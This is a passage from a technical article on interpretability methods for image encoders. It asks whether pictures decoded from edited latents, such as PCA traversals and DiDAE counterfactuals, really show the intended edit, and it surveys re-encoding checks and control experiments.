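On the circle of latents for the rotating object, the earlier move along PC1 from (1, 0) ended at (1.71, 0). The nearest point on the circle is (1, 0), so projection undoes the edit. The move from (0, 1) ended at (0.71, 1), which projects to (0.58, 0.82). The object still turns, but its coordinate along PC1 drops from 0.71 to 0.58. In the cat and dog example, projection sends points on one side of the gap to cats and points on the other side to dogs. The decoded images would then jump from cat to dog, and a researcher might attribute the jump to the encoder.

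Many recent methods project an edited latent by adding noise to it and using a diffusion model to remove the noise. Adding more noise lets the diffusion model correct the latent more. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) applies this method to language models and finds a better balance between the strength of an edit and the fluency of the text. *PIXELS* (2025) applies it to latents that combine parts of two images, and derives a bound on how far the result moves from the combined latent. Such a bound limits the total change but doesn't identify which properties change.

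The trade-off is easy to calculate for a normally distributed coordinate with mean 0 and variance λ. After adding noise of variance τ², the best estimate of the original coordinate multiplies the noisy value by

λ/(λ + τ²).

For a component with variance λ = 1, bringing an edited coordinate of 6 back to 3 requires τ² = 1, and the same projection would reduce an ordinary edit from 2 to 1. With the same τ², a component with variance 9 keeps 90% of its edit on average, while one with variance 0.25 keeps only 20%. A researcher comparing these two might conclude that the second component has little visible effect, when the projection has removed most of its edit.

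### Decoders that tolerate unusual latents

Recent work also changes the decoder so that it produces better images from imperfect latents. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) adds noise to the latents during training and explains this as reducing the decoder's sensitivity in every direction. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, similar training improved the FID of newly generated images for every encoder tested (from 16.14 to 8.38 for MAE-B), but slightly worsened the FID of reconstructed photographs.

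Lower sensitivity is a drawback when the decoder is used as a probe, because it can hide the effects of low-variance components. For a linear decoder that minimizes squared error, training with noise multiplies the response to each component by λ/(λ + τ²), where λ is the component's variance and τ is the standard deviation of the noise. With τ = 0.2, a component with variance 1 keeps 96% of its effect on the picture, while one with variance 0.01 keeps 20%. Nonlinear decoders need not follow this formula exactly, but training with noise also pushes them to ignore small differences.

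Decoders that build the picture in several steps can also be more stable. *RAC* (2026) compared a four-step decoder, based on a method closely related to diffusion, with the one-step decoder TAESD. The researchers added random noise to the latents of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the four-step decoder's pictures changed 44.6% to 80.2% less than TAESD's. The four-step decoder's advantage in pixel accuracy grew from 0.54 to 1.33 decibels as the noise increased. Each decoder used its own kind of latent, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference.

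That stability is desirable when the disturbance is an error. In a traversal, the disturbance is the edit itself, and a decoder that corrects it would produce a good image without the intended change. The experiment used only random noise, so it didn't measure how much of a deliberate edit either decoder would remove.

A decoder may tolerate small disturbances to a latent but fail under larger ones. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) added noise to compressed DINOv2 latents and found no visible change in the images below a noise level of 0.2. At higher levels, the images deteriorated faster than when the same noise was added directly to the uncompressed latents. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes such failures to overly compact sets of latents with sharp boundaries, beyond which the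 decoder can't produce meaningful images. As in the earlier noise test on DINO latents, random noise moves the latent only slightly along any one direction, so these results don't show how far a traversal can safely go.

A decoder that is robust to noise is not always robust to other unusual latents. *Robust Latent Matters* (2025) proposes measuring robustness to noise with *perturbed FID*, which compares original images with those decoded from perturbed latents. But *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models* (2026) found that robustness to perturbed latents did not help with latents from an image generator. Those latents were no further from the data than real ones, but occurred in different proportions. Training the decoder on generated latents improved its images, but the improved decoder did not transfer to a second generator. A decoder for PCA traversals would similarly need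 testing on latents edited along principal components.

A diffusion decoder can also keep a picture realistic by using information from outside the latent. To edit a particular photograph, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) finds the starting noise from which the decoder would redraw it, then decodes the edited latent from the same noise. The noise supplies details the latent does not specify, such as pose, layout and texture. The paper reports this division as an empirical finding and does not guarantee that the two sources stay separate. As in any traversal with fixed noise, the noise may therefore keep the pose fixed, but with fresh noise the decoder would no longer redraw the same photograph.

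## Does the decoded image show the edit that was made?

If the starting noise can fix the pose of an edited face, a researcher can't tell from the picture alone which features came from the latent. The decoder may add changes that the edit did not specify, such as glasses on a face that the researcher only meant to make older. It may also hide the edit by returning a typical image, so that a latent far along PC1 decodes to much the same dog as before. The decoder prior can cause both errors, and the picture may look natural in either case.

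### Natural pictures of the wrong thing

Lei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Super-Resolution in the Right Latent Space*, tested how much an image's natural appearance reveals about its content. Super-resolution turns a small or damaged photograph into a sharp one. The researchers made degraded copies of 2,000 photographs and encoded both versions with the frozen encoder DINOv3-L, averaging 23 of its layers. They then decoded eleven points along the straight line from each degraded latent to the clean one, using a decoder trained only to reconstruct clean photographs.

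They scored the pictures with several measures, including NIQE, which rates how natural a picture looks without comparing it to an original, and LPIPS, which measures how much it differs from the original photograph. Lower is better for both. NIQE fell from 9.9 for the degraded latent to 3.4 for the clean one, and LPIPS fell from 0.82 to 0.03.

For the control, Lei and colleagues moved each latent towards the clean latent of a different photograph. The final pictures looked just as natural, with a NIQE of 3.3 to 3.4, but their LPIPS never fell below 0.74. The decoder worked correctly, since the endpoint was the latent of a real photograph. A naturalness score therefore can't distinguish the intended point in latent space from any other point that decodes well.

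Another of their experiments produced something close to both errors in one decoder. In the finished super-resolution model, they replaced eight of the 23 layers with average values from the training set, which removed any information those layers held about the particular photograph. Replacing the eight shallowest layers shifted the colours and contrast and made the decoder draw structures that did not match the input. Pixel accuracy fell from 23.7 to 16.4 decibels, but the MUSIQ quality rating hardly changed (70.5 before and 70.7 after), although some other quality ratings fell slightly.

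Without the eight deepest layers, the decoder instead produced a plausible generic texture, and pixel accuracy rose to 24.6 decibels. A viewer could easily mistake that texture for something encoded in the latent, although it appeared because information was missing.

### Details that no decoder can recover

Better training can't remove every false detail. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) studies measurements y = f(x) + e, where x is the true image, f is a known process such as an MRI scan, and e is noise of size less than ε. The *feasible set* of y contains every realistic image that could have produced y. A decoder is *consistent* if applying f to its output reproduces y to within ε.

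Their theory allows any continuous f, so f can also be an encoder. The latent then replaces y, and ε is the distance within which the researcher treats two latents as the same.

Suppose the true image x shows a dog without a collar, and a consistent decoder returns x + d, where d is a collar. Applying f to this output gives a result within ε of y, and y itself is within ε of f(x). Therefore

‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2ε.

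The encoder gives the dog nearly the same latent with or without the collar, so re-encoding the decoded image cannot reveal the false detail.

A consistent decoder can't avoid such errors either. If two images in the feasible set differ by D, any single output is wrong by at least D/2 for one of them. Iagaru and colleagues prove a version of this for decoders that return several outputs. If the outputs differ by no more than η, and η is less than half the width of the feasible set, the decoder adds false details for at least one of the images in that set. The same is true of a decoder whose output hardly changes when y changes slightly, so training with noise doesn't prevent these errors.

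These theorems assume that the decoder returns only realistic images. They prove that a problem image exists, but not how often one occurs. There may also be no image that encodes even approximately to an edited latent, in which case the latent's feasible set is empty and no decoder can be consistent there.

Iagaru and colleagues also estimate the width of a feasible set from data. They find every image in a collection whose measurement lies within ε of y and take the largest difference between any two. A researcher could do this for an encoder without a decoder. If two photographs have almost the same latent but different backgrounds, the latent does not fully determine the background. The estimate approaches the true width from below as the collection grows. But when latents have hundreds of coordinates, very few photographs will have nearly equal ones, so the estimate could remain far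 too low.

### The same problem in pictures from brain activity

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they try to reconstruct what a person or animal is looking at. In a common approach, they record brain activity, use regression to predict the picture's latent from the recording, and decode that latent with a pretrained image generator. The generator can produce an attractive picture even if the recording contributed little to it.

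*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) traced part of the problem to the regression. When the training pictures fall into clusters, the predicted latents collapse into a subspace of the training set, which the paper calls *output dimension collapse*. In a linear regression, this happens because every predicted latent is a weighted sum of training latents. If these form K tight clusters, the predictions can vary substantially in only about K dimensions, however varied the new pictures are. In the paper's simulations, training on more clusters let the regression predict latents outside the training set.

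A later review, *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (2025), also attributes collapse to a lack of variety in the training data. It adds that models such as CLIP may have been trained on pictures similar to the test pictures, which could make the results look better than they are.

*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) explains that the less the output depends on the brain recording, the closer it comes to the generator's typical image for the inferred class. Because realism is weak evidence of fidelity, the review recommends measuring this dependence with a null-signal control. It reports that researchers obtained convincing pictures even from randomized brain data by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best output.

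Common accuracy scores can also be high despite this problem. Many studies use two-way identification, which counts how often a decoded picture is closer to the original than to a randomly chosen alternative. If the test pictures come from K equally common categories and the decoded picture conveys only the category, the comparison succeeds whenever the alternative belongs to another category, and half the time when it belongs to the same one. The score is then 1 − 1/(2K), which is 95% for ten categories.

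*MEIcoder* (Sobotka, Baroni and Antolík, 2025) compared several decoders on recordings of 8,587 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. MindEye2, which relies on pretrained generative models, produced fairly sharp but spatially inaccurate pictures. It scored 94.6% on two-way identification using features from an early layer of a classifier, but its pixels correlated with the original's at only 0.56. The paper's own decoder, which used the pattern that most excites each neuron and no pretrained generator, scored 99.8% and 0.68. The comparison may disadvantage MindEye2, which was built for human brain scans.

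In these studies, the researcher can compare the decoded image with the picture the person or mouse saw. A traversal has no such picture to compare against, but the researcher knows which coordinate should have changed and can encode the decoded image to check whether it did.

### Editing a photograph within the observed range

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* includes this check in DiDAE, the method that redraws a photograph from its own starting noise. DiDAE is meant to reveal which visual features a classifier relies on. It changes one coordinate of a photograph's latent and tests whether the classifier's decision changes:

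1. Encode the photograph x with a frozen encoder, usually CLIP, which gives the latent z.
2. Find the noise from which a diffusion decoder, trained on this encoder's latents, redraws x when it receives z.
3. Read the coordinate c of z along a direction v, and choose a new value c′ at one end of the range observed on validation images.
4. Compute z′ = z + (c′ − c)·v and decode it from the same noise.

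For most experiments, the researchers stored separate noise for each denoising step, chosen so that decoding the unedited latent reproduces the original photograph almost exactly. This makes pairs of pictures easy to compare. But the accurate reconstruction isn't evidence that z contains the photograph's details, because the stored noise can supply whatever z lacks.

The stored noise can also hide an edit. The researchers note that with the decoder they used on ImageNet photographs, the noisy starting state can almost determine the picture, so the edit has little effect. Starting from a state that retains less of the photograph makes the edit more visible but preserves the original less well. The researchers also used guidance to amplify the edit.

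DiDAE can get its directions from three sources. Without labels, it can use the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the centred latents, which gives the same directions as PCA. With labels, it can find perpendicular directions whose coordinates match the labels as closely as possible. It can also take them from a sparse autoencoder, which can have more directions than the latent has dimensions. The sparse autoencoder for CLIP had 6,144 directions for 768-dimensional latents.

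Moving a coordinate to the end of its *empirical range*, the interval between the smallest and largest observed coordinates, gives each image its own step length. The researchers compared this with fixed factors l, which change a coordinate c to (1 − l)·c. A factor of 1 sets the coordinate to zero, and a factor of 2 reverses its sign. On celebrity faces, factors up to 1 barely changed the picture, and factors of 5 or more produced off-manifold results. Edits to the end of the empirical range avoided both problems. The evidence is example pictures, decoded with the less accurate of two methods for recovering the noise.

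A fixed factor works poorly because the size of the move depends on the image's starting coordinate. With l = 5, a coordinate of 0.2 moves to −0.8, while a coordinate of 2 moves to −8. If the observed range runs from −3 to 3, the first edit is modest, but the second lands far outside the data.

A weakness of the empirical range is that it depends on the most extreme images in the validation set, so a larger set permits longer edits. The largest of 1,000 normally distributed coordinates is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100,000 is about 4.4. The range also limits only one coordinate, so an edit can still produce an impossible combination of coordinates, as in the earlier diamond example.

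The researchers tested SVD on synthetic pictures of a small square, using an encoder trained to predict four known factors: the square's horizontal position, vertical position and brightness, and the brightness of the background. The first component changed the brightness of the square and the fourth changed that of the background, but the second and third each mixed horizontal and vertical position. PCA tends to mix two factors when they have equal variance. The paper attributes the mixing to SVD, not to the decoder, and directions fitted to the labels separated the two positions.

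The rotation did little harm in the next task, in which the researchers used edited pictures to retrain a classifier that had wrongly relied on the background to judge the square's brightness. Edits along SVD directions closed 78.2% of the gap to perfect accuracy, compared with 79.2% for labelled directions. Neither brightness factor lay along the two mixed components, so the result doesn't show that the same directions can be trusted in a study of position.

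### Encoding the picture again

DiDAE can rank thousands of directions by their effect on a classifier. It first fits a linear approximation of the classifier in latent space and uses it to count how often an edit should reverse the decision. It then decodes those edits and counts how often the real classifier reverses its decision. Finally, it runs a *re-encoding check*, which encodes each image that reversed the decision and verifies that the intended coordinate moved in the requested direction.

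The researchers tried this on a classifier that distinguished fireboats from lifeboats. They had made it rely on water jets by training it only on fireboat images in which the sparse autoencoder's water-jet feature was active and lifeboat images in which it was not. As expected, the water-jet direction ranked first. It had 444 predicted reversals in latent space but only 109 in decoded images, 92 of which passed the re-encoding check. Another direction, which automatic labelling had named "hertfordshire", ranked second in latent space with 309 reversals, but only 4 were verified, so a ranking based on latents alone would have greatly exaggerated its importance.

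Most of the water jet cases that were lost, 335 of them, were lost before the re-encoding check. The decoded images may not have shown these edits, or the linear approximation may have predicted the classifier's response badly. The counts don't show which, because DiDAE re-encodes only the images that changed the classifier's decision. Re-encoding the other 335 would show whether the coordinate had moved in them too.

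Of the 109 pictures that changed the decision, 84% passed. If the coordinate had moved up or down at random, only about half would have passed, so the decoder seems to have carried many of the edits into the pictures. But the check uses only the sign of the change, so a picture would pass even if it contained only a small fraction of the requested edit.

Measuring the size of the change gives a stricter test. Let δ be the requested change along component vₖ. Decode z and z′ from the same noise, encode both pictures, and call the difference between the two new latents Δ. Then

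g = (vₖ·Δ)/δ

is the share of the edit that survived, and the length of Δ − (vₖ·Δ)·vₖ measures how much else changed in the latent.

Suppose the requested change is (6, 0, 0), along the first of three components. The sign check accepts both Δ = (1.2, 0.3, 0.1) and Δ = (5.7, 4, 1). In the first case, g = 0.2, and the decoded image doesn't show most of the edit. In the second, g = 0.95, but the latent has also moved 4.1 units in other directions.

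DiDAE used a stricter check in an experiment with synthetic pictures that each contained about four three-digit numbers. The researchers switched off one feature of a sparse autoencoder, decoded the result and encoded it again. They kept the before-and-after pair only if that feature, and no other, had switched off. In the pairs they published, one number disappears and its neighbours stay. These examples show that a clean edit is possible, but not how often it happens, because the check removed the failed edits.

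The researchers also tested the boat directions on real photographs. They judged three of the directions, including the water jet, to be misleading cues, and retrained the classifier on edited pictures to reduce its reliance on them. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a water jet, and from 98.8% to 99.3% on those with one. The larger gain on photographs without a water jet supports the interpretation of the water-jet direction, and nobody had to judge decoded versions of the test photographs to measure it. But the retraining covered all three directions together, so the gain can't be attributed to the water jet alone.

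The verified edits were not always small or easy to interpret. For a classifier of freight and passenger railway cars, moving along a direction that automatic labelling had named "tracks" often changed the whole scene to a central view down a receding track, sometimes without any car, instead of adding rails. The researchers suggest that the decoder may have to jump between scenes because ImageNet contains many separate kinds, but they did not test this.

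Verification also confirms only that a coefficient moved, not what the coefficient means. A direction that combines several properties can pass verification every time and still have no useful name. For the railway cars, the decoded pictures did help to correct bad names, because they showed that the directions "bin" and "travelling" both changed the body of the car, which their names would not suggest.

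### Controls for the remaining explanations

Each of the following controls addresses a different explanation for what appears in a decoded picture.

| Control | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any move of this size has the same effect | Whether other components have that effect |
| Untrained encoder | The images and the network's structure produce the effect without training | Whether the network uses the property |
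| Second decoder | One decoder's habits produce the effect | Habits that both decoders learned from the same images |
| Several noise samples | One starting noise produces the effect | Details the decoder adds every time |
| Raters who don't know the direction | The researcher's expectations shape the description | Whether the change was in the latent |

In the super-resolution study, Lei and colleagues also moved each degraded latent along a **random direction**, by the same distance as along the true path. NIQE stayed at about 9.9, and LPIPS fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. The decoder therefore doesn't sharpen an image after just any move, so its training with noise is unlikely to explain the improvement along the true path.

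In a traversal, comparing a step along PC1 with a random step of the same length can be unfair. A random direction usually has much less variance than PC1, so the random edit may look worse just because it lies further outside the data. A second comparison should use steps of equal numbers of standard deviations, preferably along random mixtures of the leading components. Re-encoding the randomly edited images also shows how often the PC1 coordinate changes when the edit was not meant to change it.

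**Untrained encoders** matter because random networks preserve a surprising amount of information. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated inputs that depended on two known factors and passed them through networks with random weights. When these networks had about 100 units, a linear readout recovered both factors almost perfectly, as it did from trained networks.

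Kutluozen and colleagues found that in a random network with 1,024 units, about 70% of the variance along PC1 was a linear function of the two factors. A first component that follows a known property is therefore weak evidence that training created it. Training made a difference to the share of total variance in the first two components, which was 25% in the random network and 99.6% in a network trained to predict the factors with a penalty on large weights. In six pretrained image encoders, they found more structure than random features would produce, but the known factors were far from accounting for most of the variance. Their measures are linear, so a factor that the encoder represents along a curve also scores low.

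To apply this control to a traversal, the researcher would give the same network random weights, fit a new PCA and train a new decoder on its latents. If the decoded pictures turn a head just as cleanly, the pose direction doesn't depend on what the encoder learned. That result wouldn't show that the latents lack pose information, since even an untrained network's latents might contain it.

Using a second decoder can change the apparent result considerably. In a test of DiDAE on celebrity faces, edits reversed the classifier's decision in 53.0% of attempts with the original decoder and 48.8% with a representation autoencoder. Retraining on the edited faces closed 32.7% of the gap to perfect accuracy with the original decoder, but only 18.3% with the other. When only the method for recovering the noise was changed, to a less accurate one, edits reversed the decision in 44.5% of attempts and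 retraining closed 21.3% of the gap. Each number comes from a single run. Ideally, the two decoders should be trained on different photographs, since decoders trained on the same celebrities may both add glasses to older faces.

**Several noise samples** help separate the latent's contribution from the decoder's, because features that stay constant across the samples can be attributed to the latent. The theorem about narrow outputs limits this inference. Ten samples may all show a collar because the decoder varies too little, even though many dogs without collars have nearly the same latent. The randomized brain data show why a study should also fix the number of samples in advance and report them all. The DiDAE paper shows every attempt for 16 randomly drawn faces alongside four selected successes, so readers can judge how typical the successes are.

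Raters who don't know how each picture was made can reduce the influence of the researcher's expectations. Lei and colleagues showed participants the degraded photograph, the original and two restorations, without naming the methods. They randomized the positions of the restorations, gave each person three easy trials to identify careless answers, and set their rules for excluding people before collecting data. Against the closest competitor, the vote was 101 to 91 with 27 ties, which is consistent with no real preference.

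A traversal study could use pairs decoded from the same unedited latent as its easy trials, since anyone who describes a large change in an identical pair is probably guessing. In DiDAE's ImageNet tests, the first author judged what each direction meant, and the paper proposes a blinded human study as future work. Even blinded raters could agree on a change that came from the decoder rather than the edit, so their agreement can't replace the re-encoding check.

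### What the encoder and decoder can both miss

An edit can also pass the re-encoding check for the wrong reason. The decoder was trained on this encoder's latents, so both can miss the same details, as with the dog's collar. A faint pattern might also move the intended coordinate while the picture looks the same to a person. The DiDAE paper acknowledges a similar weakness in most of its own measures, since a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data could score well without changing anything meaningful in the picture.

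Encoding the picture with a different encoder makes such coincidences less likely. DiDAE did something similar in the boat test, where it edited CLIP latents but the classifier used DINOv3 features, so the 109 changed decisions came from differences that affected a second encoder. They don't prove that the difference was a water jet, and two encoders trained on similar photographs may still share some blind spots.

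A researcher can measure simple properties directly from the image, without an encoder. DiDAE read the brightness of each synthetic square from the pixels, since the square's position was known. The same approach could work for the overall brightness of a photograph or the position of a bright object on a dark background. Age, breed and facial expression can't be measured this way, so claims about them depend more on the other controls.
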